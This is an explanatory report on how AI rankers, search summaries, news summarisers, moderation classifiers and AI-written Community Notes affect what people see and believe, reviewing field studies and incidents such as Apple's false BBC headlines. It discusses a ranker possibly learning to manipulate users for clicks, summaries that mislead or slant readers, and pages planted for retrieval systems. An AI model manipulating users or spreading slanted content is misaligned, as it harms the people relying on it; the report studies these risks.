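One of the conditions exists in deployed systems. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), by Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google, describes a YouTube recommender that learned from rewards summed over several hours of activity. That is long enough for the recommender to be rewarded for a video that leads to a long session, but probably too short for it to be rewarded for a change of political outlook that takes months.

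None of the field evidence shows a deployed ranker that has learned to change its users because changed users click more. A ranker that simply promoted popular posts could have caused the shift on X. In the YouTube bot study, recommendations pulled the most partisan viewers towards the centre, the opposite of what Russell's account predicts. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings increased the time people spent on X by about 20 seconds a day on desktop computers. This suggests that X's own ranker had not found the best way to hold people's attention, let alone a subtle way of changing them.

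A platform could test Russell's claim by giving one random group of users a ranker trained on the next click and another group a ranker trained on clicks over several months. If he is right, the second ranker should get fewer clicks at first, and its users should become more predictable over time. No platform appears to have published such a test.

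## What changes when the AI writes the summary?

A search engine or a feed ranks other people's words, and a reader who distrusts the first item can open the second. An AI summary puts the model's own words in front of those items, and fewer readers go on to open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites Pew's analysis of Google searches, in which users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and 15% when none did. That comparison can't show that the summary caused the difference, because the questions that bring up a summary may be easier to answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports causal evidence from a randomised field experiment, in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and users were no more satisfied.

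### From a question to an answer

Google calls the summaries at the top of its search results AI Overviews. A version of its Gemini model writes them from web pages the search system found, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a resident asks what the bus plan means for people who work nights. The system retrieves pages that might help, such as the transport authority's announcement, a newspaper report, the hospital union's objection and a forum thread. It selects a few, the model condenses those into a paragraph, and the system adds links as citations.

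Each step can introduce an error or a slant. The search may miss the union's page, or return a page that somebody planted for the model to find. The selection may favour the authority's announcement because it matches the wording of the question. The model may summarise "the last bus will stop running" as "evening services will change". A citation may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim beside it.

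A point reaches the reader only if every step keeps it. If the search finds the union's objection 70% of the time, the selection then keeps it 60% of the time, and the model mentions it in half of the remaining cases, it appears in only 21% of answers (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), even though each step keeps it at least half the time.

Google also decides whether to show a summary at all, and doesn't publish its exact criteria. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions, 9.5% for the rest, and 7.5% for politics. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a summary for 96.4% of about 3,600 health questions that September. The two figures are compatible because most trending searches are short phrases about sport or entertainment, while the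 health questions averaged 44 words. Someone who types out a full question, perhaps because she knows little about the subject, is much more likely to get an answer written by the model.

Google can change which searches get an AI summary without telling anyone. Aral and colleagues sent it the same 12,000 queries from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. The number of countries where summaries appeared rose from 7 to 229, and the share of Covid queries that got one rose from 1% to 66%. The researchers link the Covid increase to an order Donald Trump signed on the first day of his second term, which ended federal efforts against Covid misinformation. But they measured only once each year, so they can't tell when the increase happened, and summaries also became more common on every other subject.

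### Which sources the model uses

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that, on average, 29.8% of the sites cited in a summary did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although Google describes the citations as drawn from "top web results". In the health study, the summaries cited only 44.4% of the pages that ranked in the top five. Commercial publishers such as WebMD made up a larger share of the summaries' citations than of the ordinary results, while government bodies and academic hospitals made up a smaller share.

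Researchers disagree about whether the model's sources are worse than ordinary search results, largely because they use different baselines. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored news sites for credibility from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. The summaries' sources averaged 0.73. The whole first page of results averaged 0.62, largely because half of its links led to social media and similar sites. But the first result averaged 0.78, and the first five were almost level with the summaries' sources. Since few people read far down the page, the top results are the fairer comparison, and the summaries' sources are slightly less credible than those.

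Agnoli and colleagues also found that the ordinary results scored slightly better on four of six measures of quality. Aral and colleagues, who sorted sites into broader classes, found that AI search had more low-credibility sources, fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary search. This political slant is relative to ordinary search, which may have a slant of its own.

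### How much the sources support

To test the condensing step, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery broke 7,491 summaries into 98,020 individual facts and had a language model compare each one with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the facts, usually because no cited page mentioned them. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all the facts. For example, one summary described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but its source explained that the craft would loop around without entering orbit.

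The true rate may be lower, because the researchers couldn't read social media pages and weather forecasts often changed between when Google wrote a summary and when the researchers saved the page. If social media supported every doubtful fact in the summaries that cited it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Health summaries did better than average, with 94.8% of their facts supported.

Agnoli and colleagues got a far worse result for health, estimating that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements (uncertainty range 45% to 69%). Their questions were longer and harder, and the other study included only 74 health summaries. They also checked larger pieces of text, so a statement could fail because of one unsupported detail. Their checking program was stricter than human readers, and their correction for this relied on a sample of only 100 statements.

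An unsupported statement can still be true. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against marking schemes written by doctors, and found that summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate. Summaries that cited nothing scored about as well as the others. This may be because the model writes mostly from what it learned in training and the system then looks for pages that seem to fit. If so, improving the sources might do little to improve the answer. But Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which citations increased people's trust in AI answers even when the citations were wrong or invented.

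Under the marking schemes, 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost were for leaving something out. The summaries earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, though the doctors had written the schemes for chatbots, which give longer answers. A patient who doesn't know what a good answer would contain can't notice these omissions.

Some errors were more dangerous than omissions. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim. The summaries did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% recommended care with suitable urgency.

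### One answer in place of many

Aral and colleagues found that AI answers contained less varied information than ordinary search results in every category of question they tested. The gap remained after they had a model rewrite samples of both in the same style, so the AI answers' uniform prose doesn't fully explain it. Some variety is inevitably lost when a paragraph replaces a page of results. This does no harm when a question has one right answer, but it may hide disagreement when the answer is disputed.

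The evidence on the range of sources is less clear. Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked to the thousand most visited websites more often than ordinary search did. But in the audit of trending searches, the five most cited sites supplied 20% of the summaries' citations, while the five most common sites on the first page of results supplied 47% of its links. The two studies used different queries in different years, and a system can spread its citations across many sites even if most of those sites are well known. A summary that cites many sources may still present few views, because the model can take the same point from each.

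A summary may also make one-sided evidence look disputed. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) describes a test in which Kateryna Kasianenko and two colleagues searched for two conspiracy theories and collected the results for a week in January 2026. One theory is that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. The other is that "15-minute cities", an idea for putting shops and services within a short walk of people's homes, are a plan to control residents.

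Summaries about aircraft trails, the subject of the older theory, seldom mentioned the conspiracy. Google had demoted such results after researchers criticised it in 2015. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Queries that hinted at a belief in the conspiracy got noticeably different answers from neutral ones. Most of those answers rejected the theory, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". The ordinary results were not a safe alternative, because they included videos and posts that promoted the same beliefs.

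A written answer can correct a false premise in a question, which a list of links can't do. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. A search engine that matches the words of such a question may well return pages that share its premise.

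### News and science in fewer words

The best-known test of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four chatbots. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of these answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had problems with their sources. The companies have since replaced the models, so the exact rates are out of date.

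*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. The researchers used the summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser to condense each of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. The rest contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted, usually because of loose wording or added background. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

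A browser that summarizes an open article doesn't find or choose sources, so two of the four steps can't go wrong. The studies also counted different things.

| Study | Material | Unit | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Google summaries, trending searches | Single fact | 11.0% unsupported |
| Xia and colleagues | Browser summaries of one article | Sentence | 17.2% unsupported |
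| Agnoli and colleagues | Google summaries, health questions | Cited statement | About 43% unsupported |
| BBC and EBU | Chatbot answers about news | Whole answer | 45% with a significant problem |

A small share of contradicted sentences can affect a much larger share of summaries. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues examined by hand had about ten sentences each. If 2.5% of sentences were contradicted and these were scattered at random, roughly 22% of summaries would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same summaries.

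The browsers also changed the tone of the news. Among articles that expressed anger, 56.1% got a calmer summary, while only 2.3% of the other articles got a summary that added anger. Of the articles with an ideological slant, 30.8% got a more neutral summary, and 2.6% of neutral articles got a slanted one. These results count against the fear that AI summaries generally inflame political news. They also show that summaries can have a lot of editorial influence, since a reader may never learn that the original article was angry.

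The softening was uneven. On average, the browsers neutralised 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but 22.6% of articles hostile to them. The rates for Democrats were 34.9% and 33.3%. Edge had the widest gap, neutralising 53% of articles favourable to Republicans and 24% of hostile ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the original articles may have expressed praise and criticism in different ways, so that summarising removes one more easily than the other.

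Whether the result favours or disadvantages Republicans depends on the baseline. The sample contained 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and only 835 favourable ones. At the average rates, a browser would neutralise about 950 of the hostile articles and 344 of the favourable ones, removing more criticism of Republicans than praise. But the remaining hostile articles would outnumber the favourable ones by 6.6 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 before. These figures leave out the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side.

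A calm, mostly accurate summary can still mislead by dropping a qualification. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries that ten language models had written of scientific texts. A summary overgeneralised if, for example, it turned a finding that a treatment had worked for the patients in a trial into a claim that the treatment works. Some of the models overgeneralised in up to 73% of their summaries. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely.

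Later models may do better, but an ordinary fact check could easily miss this kind of error, because each word may have some basis in the source and only the scope of the claim has changed.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

In December 2024, Apple launched an iPhone feature in Britain that condensed a stack of notifications into a line or two. It used a language model small enough to run on the phone, with about three billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. Within days, the feature summarized a set of BBC News alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The claim appeared beside the BBC's logo, together with two accurate headlines.

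More errors followed in January. One summary said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had not yet played the final. Another said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the BBC's story was about a Brazilian player. In November, a summary had turned a *New York Times* alert about an international warrant for the Israeli prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

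The BBC complained, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025. Later that year it restored them as an option, with a warning that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

The model could barely do more than shorten text, and no one meant to deceive anyone. The false headlines mattered because they appeared on readers' lock screens under a trusted broadcaster's name. A more capable model would probably have made fewer of these mistakes, so in this case the AI's weakness was part of the danger. The BBC couldn't check what Apple was showing, because each phone wrote its own summaries from whatever alerts had piled up. It depended on readers to send screenshots, and readers could recognise a false report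 of a suicide much more easily than a missing qualification.

### What a one-sided summary does to readers

Before chatbots were common, Google showed short answers in a box above its results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested such boxes on the imitation search engine from the earlier experiments on rankings. As in those experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and most knew almost nothing about either.

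Adding a biased box to a ranking with the same bias changed little. The VMP (the percentage gain in the favoured candidate's supporters) was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, a biased box appeared above results that alternated between the two candidates. Alternating the results had prevented any shift in the British experiment on rankings, but with the box added, the VMP was 38.6%. If about half the participants preferred the favoured candidate at first, about 19 people in every 100 moved to that candidate. A balanced list offered little protection against a one-sided answer above it.

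The box was extremely blunt, with text such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". Only 119 people saw one in the second experiment, and their ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not change significantly. They may have had no reason to prefer either politician and so followed the only clear recommendation on the page. That would still be influence, but we could infer little from it about voters who already have reasons to prefer a candidate.

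A third experiment used an imitation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which gave spoken answers about two other Australian politicians. Both groups heard nearly the same claims with the names swapped. One answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, and six answers produced 65.8%. The listeners had no list of results to check and no other information about the candidates apart from a short biography.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more realistic test with 2,004 American adults. Each saw a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, either at the top of the page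 or in the middle. A language model had written the summary under instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

The summaries contained only information from the results. Any difference from the control group, which saw only the results, must therefore come from the selection and repetition of that information. Participants answered on six-point scales, and the table shows how far the average answer moved towards the view the summary supported.

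| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 points (could be chance) | 0.35 points |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 points (could be chance) | 0.34 points |

Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Policy support clearly shifted only when the summary described harms. However, the difference between the effects of warnings and good news could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that warnings are more persuasive.

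Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Putting summaries lower on the page would therefore remove only part of their influence. The summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI.

Xu, Dash and colleagues measured attitudes right after participants viewed the page, in sessions that typically took under five minutes, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted. Participants also couldn't click on anything. In real life, some readers would open a result and find the other side, while others would read the summary and skip the results, which the study's page showed to everyone. The summaries were also more one-sided than most real ones, so the shift of a quarter of a standard deviation can't be applied to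 the average AI Overview. It is best taken as the effect of a strong slant on people who hadn't chosen to look up the subject.

### When readers see the originals as well

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI summaries of customer reviews and the reviews themselves affect people's ratings of products. The 278 participants read sellers' descriptions of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog lead, and rated each one. They then saw either an AI summary of the product's reviews or four of the reviews, rated the product again, saw the other source and gave a final rating. The researchers made each summary positive or negative by reversing the judgements in Amazon's own summary, and they varied the tone of the reviews separately, so the two sources often disagreed.

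People moved towards the summary by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it first, but by 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. People who began with the summary formed an impression from it and revised that impression if the reviews contradicted it. When people began with the reviews, a later summary often didn't change their impression. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first.

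The comparison may overstate the influence of reviews. The researchers chose four reviews that were all good or all bad, whereas a real shopper finds a mixture and may have thousands to read. Reviews are also longer and more vivid than a summary, and one customer's account of a camera failing in the middle of a job may be more memorable than the word "unreliable". Participants were buying for an imaginary friend, with none of their own money at stake.

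Even so, the result suggests that the original sources can correct a misleading summary if people read them, as the experiment made sure everyone did. On Amazon and Google, the summary usually comes first and readers decide whether to go on to the sources. The field experiment on Google's summaries found that people do so less often when a summary is there.

Readers may not realise that they need the correction. Participants ranked the reviews as the most helpful source, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Yet in about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful when the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5%. A survey asking people how much AI summaries influence them would therefore probably underestimate the effect, even if everyone answered honestly.

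## What can a moderation system do by removing or hiding things?

In the experiment with product reviews, people who read the reviews as well as the AI summary could correct a misleading first impression. Readers can do this only while the originals are available. A moderation system can delete them, make them hard to find, or delay them until nobody needs them.

### Removal, demotion and delay

Removal deletes a post or suspends the account behind it. Demotion leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people, usually by lowering its score in the feed ranking. Delay keeps a post from readers temporarily, because the platform either holds it for review or takes it down by mistake and restores it later.

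Delaying a post can do nearly as much as removing it, because most posts get most of their views early. Suppose the hospital workers' union posts about the bus plan, and the post gets half of its remaining views every six hours. If the platform hides the post as soon as it appears and restores it twelve hours later under its original date, the post loses three-quarters of its views. If the council votes during those twelve hours, the post can't affect the result, but the platform's records will show a mistake corrected within a day.

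Readers rarely notice that a post has been removed or demoted, because the feed shows no gap. Authors are usually told about a removal, but someone whose post is demoted may see only that few people read it, which could equally mean that it was dull. In the spring of 2020, 44% of the videos YouTube removed had no views and over 70% had fewer than ten, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Removing a video this early is excellent if it shows a terrorist attack, but it also means that almost nobody except the uploader can object to a wrongful removal.

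People notice when something they already use disappears. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the effects in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). Many Chinese users installed software to get around the block, and some then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years.

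### Why most removals can be mistakes

Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day, and 0.1% of them break its rules. Its classifier catches 95% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Posts | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a rule | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Break no rule | 99,900,000 | 499,500 | 99,400,500 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 594,500 | 99,405,500 |

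Of the 594,500 posts removed, 499,500 broke no rule, so 84% of removals are mistakes. Permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on permitted posts produces more removals than a high success rate on forbidden ones. The classifier is correct on 99.5% of all posts, but a program that never removed anything would be correct on 99.9%.

Now suppose two political sides write equal numbers of permitted posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of one side's and 0.6% of the other's. The first side loses 199,800 posts a day and the second loses 299,700, which is 50% more. The total is still 499,500, so the platform's overall accuracy doesn't change, and a test that measured only accuracy would not detect the slant.

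The removals affect what readers see much less than they affect authors. Afterwards, the favoured side has 50.05% of the permitted posts instead of 50%, a difference that no reader could detect and that would hardly change anyone's opinion. Uneven errors matter to readers only when they are concentrated, for example on one subject, on an account with millions of followers or on the day before a vote.

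### What the platforms report

In 2020, the pandemic sent many of YouTube's human reviewers home, which created something close to a natural experiment. Reviewers normally clear millions of videos each quarter that the software has wrongly flagged. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between removing less and letting the software remove videos without review, knowing that some would break no rule. The company chose to let the software act without review. It removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, and software first detected 95% of them (Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020)).

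The number of appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. But uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so appeals reversed at most about 1.5% of all removals. The share of removals that were mistakes could be much higher, since many people don't bother to appeal, but it is probably below 50%, since people with a good case are more likely to try. YouTube later planned to bring back more human review.

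Automated removal has since become normal. TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them by automation, and reinstated 8.8 million after further review (Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*). Reinstatements amount to 4.8% of removals, but this figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody reviewed.

Meta publishes a better measure, the share of removals that were correct, which it calls precision. Staff check a sample of removed posts against the rules, so the figure doesn't depend on who appeals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. About 9% of Facebook's removals were mistakes, compared with 84% in the example. To reach 91% precision with the example's other numbers unchanged, the classifier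 could wrongly flag only about one in 10,600 permitted posts, instead of one in 200. Real systems reach this precision partly because they act only when a violation is fairly certain, and partly because much of what they remove is obvious spam.

A moderation system with a low error rate can still make many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in three months. Even at a tenth of that rate, the company would have wrongly removed tens of millions of items.

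A system's overall precision can also hide a high error rate in one category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 10 million posts for incitement with 50% precision. The combined precision would be about 91%, even though half of the incitement removals, which are the most likely to involve politics, would be wrong.

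Precision also measures how closely moderation decisions follow rules that the company wrote, so a system could have perfect precision while enforcing a rule that burdened one side. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions rather than acting on reports of illegal content.

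Large language models are now replacing many of Meta's human reviewers. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the models handled about half of review requests by June. Meta told the newspaper that the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations, while some employees warned that the change was too fast. Precision on Instagram was only somewhat above 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so it seems to have risen during the change, and the models don't appear to have made removals less accurate on average. A central system can still fail everywhere at once, as when a bug in late 2025 more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

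### Whose posts get removed by mistake

The best-known evidence of uneven errors concerns dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the training tweets. Labellers who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in rated fewer of the African American ones as offensive.

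Language can make an even larger difference. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites a leaked Meta document, according to which the company's systems for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If that means 77% of the deletions were mistaken, the figure is close to the one in the worked example, probably because very few Arabic posts promote terrorism.

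Newer tools have not removed the problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they tended to treat the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hatred, so they flagged posts that argued against hate speech. They also missed hatred expressed in coded terms. TikTok's automated systems wrongly removed a video about misinformation, made by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, for "violent and criminal behaviour". TikTok's reviewers then rejected the charity's appeal (Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*).

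For language models, the evidence is less direct. Companies often train them with reward models, which are programs that score possible answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that these programs matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American Language than for mainstream white English, and often scored it lower. A moderator built on a model trained this way might inherit the bias, but the study didn't test removals. Meta (2026) says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. This is a gain for people whose languages weren't covered before, but the newer systems may still make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and the headline precision figures don't show whether they do.

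### Two political cases from autumn 2026

During Brazil's presidential election that October, errors came close to clustering in a way that could matter to readers. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign told the electoral court that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "future prisoner" into "future president". *Folha de S. Paulo*, a Brazilian newspaper, reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not. On October 15, the court ordered the company to treat the candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day.

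Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors differed between the candidates, which it thought undermined Meta's explanation. But a technical fault can treat candidates unequally without anyone intending it, as when a classifier has an error rate of 0.4% for one side and 0.6% for the other. Meta may therefore be right that the errors were technical, but that would not answer the complaint of unequal treatment. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that it had been treated unfairly too, and Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes. Nobody has measured whether the restrictions reduced either candidate's support.

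In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes on October 17, at the height of a national day of action to encourage early voting. A company spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing and commenting. The next day he said instead that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the first explanation was even partly right, this was a predictable kind of error, because a sudden burst of activity is typical of both a spam network and a protest movement on its biggest day. A system that looks for such bursts will tend to block legitimate users when they most need access.

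### AI-written Community Notes

Platforms can also leave a misleading post up and attach a correction. On X, volunteers propose short notes with sources, other volunteers rate them, and a note appears publicly only if raters who normally disagree find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. A note therefore works somewhat like a mild demotion, except that readers can see it and judge the reason for themselves.

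AI systems have been able to propose Community Notes since September 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes the arrangement, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for the company that runs X, report that in June 2026 their own AI writer accounted for 41% of proposed notes, 52% of the notes that went public and 55% of the views of public notes.

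Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but they can only rate notes that somebody has proposed. The AI writer's largest pool contained 682,889 candidate posts over four weeks. A first model discarded 83% of them as unlikely to earn a successful note. After further filtering, the system submitted notes on 8,981 posts from the pool, and 946 of those posts got a public note. The first model had discarded about a quarter of the posts in the pool for which people wrote successful notes. People can therefore cover posts that the model discards, as long as enough of them keep writing notes.

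Among posts with a public note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that volunteers saw the AI's note and were satisfied. Volunteers may instead write less once an AI usually writes a note before they do, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

An independent test found that the notes themselves can be good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same set of posts. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human-written ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI cited Reuters and the BBC far more often than people did, which may have impressed some raters more than others, but Li and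 Bakker didn't test this.

Raters who criticised an AI note were more likely to say that the post hadn't needed one (37%, against 26% for human notes), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. This delay helps explain why only 13% of AI notes went public, compared with 18% of human notes, even though raters liked the AI notes at least as much.

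### What censorship does to beliefs

Studies of commercial moderation mostly count posts. The best evidence on how removal affects what people know and believe comes from China, where Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts first worked out what the censors were removing. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they downloaded posts from almost 1,400 websites before the censors could reach them, then checked later which had disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials and policies survived about as often as praise. The censors removed posts connected with protests and other gatherings, including posts that supported the government.

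In a 2014 follow-up, the three wrote their own posts, submitted them at random to 100 Chinese sites and found the same pattern. By removing only a narrow class of posts, a moderation system can therefore hide how many people are ready to act, which is the fact that matters most for collective action. A Chinese reader could still see plenty of complaints and conclude that people were free to complain.

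In *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang found that giving people free access to blocked websites changed very little on its own. They ran an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing and offered many of them free software for reaching the blocked sites. Nearly half of those offered the software didn't use it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news.

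Chen and Yang also gave some students quizzes, with small prizes for correct answers that could be found on a blocked news site. These students kept reading the site after the prizes stopped. They became better informed about events that the government censors, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about China's economy. They passed only a little of what they learned to their roommates. The censorship had worked partly by keeping students from finding out that they would value the news, much as some Google users came to prefer Bing only after being paid to try it.

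That finding probably applies to commercial platforms too. People don't look for what they don't know they are missing, so restoring a post, or pointing out that it is available elsewhere, may do little for readers who have moved on. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the students gained access to an entire foreign press after years without it, whereas a platform's mistakes remove a small share of posts and most of its users can still read newspapers and rival sites. Chinese censorship also covers all the large domestic platforms at once, and people may fear punishment for evading it.

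The boundary between company moderation and government censorship is not always clear. Meta restricted more than 27 million items under local laws in the second half of 2025. A few countries legally require it to do so automatically and at scale, so their governments censor content through the company's classifiers.

### Leaving posts up

A platform that removed nothing would avoid every mistake described so far, but the posts it left up would harm people. In 2018, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya from their homes. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by APC, a network of digital rights groups, warns that the same could happen again in the region as Meta replaces safety staff with AI. It cites a count by the Center for Countering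 Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that after Elon Musk took over X and cut its moderation teams, the use of slurs on the platform rose by 58% against gay men and 62% against transgender people. Harassment can also silence people. Those who stop posting because of threats are as absent from the feed as those whose posts a classifier removed, but they don't appear in any report's figures.

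Independent reviewers find that platforms wrongly remove some posts and wrongly leave others up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes that users brought against the large platforms. The centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 removals it was able to review, and in 63% of the more than 2,100 cases where the platform had left a reported post up, rising to 70% for reported hate speech. People bring the cases they expect to win, so these rates don't apply to moderation decisions in general.

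Making a classifier more cautious reduces wrongful removals but leaves up more posts that break the rules. Suppose the platform in the worked example acts only when its classifier is more certain, so that it wrongly flags 0.05% of permitted posts instead of 0.5% but catches only 70% of forbidden posts instead of 95%. Each day it wrongly removes 449,550 fewer posts and leaves up 25,000 more forbidden ones, or one forbidden post for every 18 permitted posts it spares. That is a good trade if the 25,000 are advertisements for fake watches, but many people would reject it if they are death threats. YouTube made a similar distinction in 2020, when it accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and its removals in those areas more than tripled.

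## Who or what could bend an intermediary, and how hard is it?

Changing one number can make a moderation classifier more cautious, and the classifier needs no new ability to apply the change. Summarisers, search engines and feeds are often just as easy to slant. The slant can come from a mistake, the company that owns the system, a single employee, outsiders who write what the system reads, or the training that produced the model. These sources are listed roughly in order of how much capability they require from the AI, and most require very little. The human effort required varies far more. Somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed a chatbot's answers with one sentence, while a Russian network published 3.6 million articles in a year for a much less certain result.

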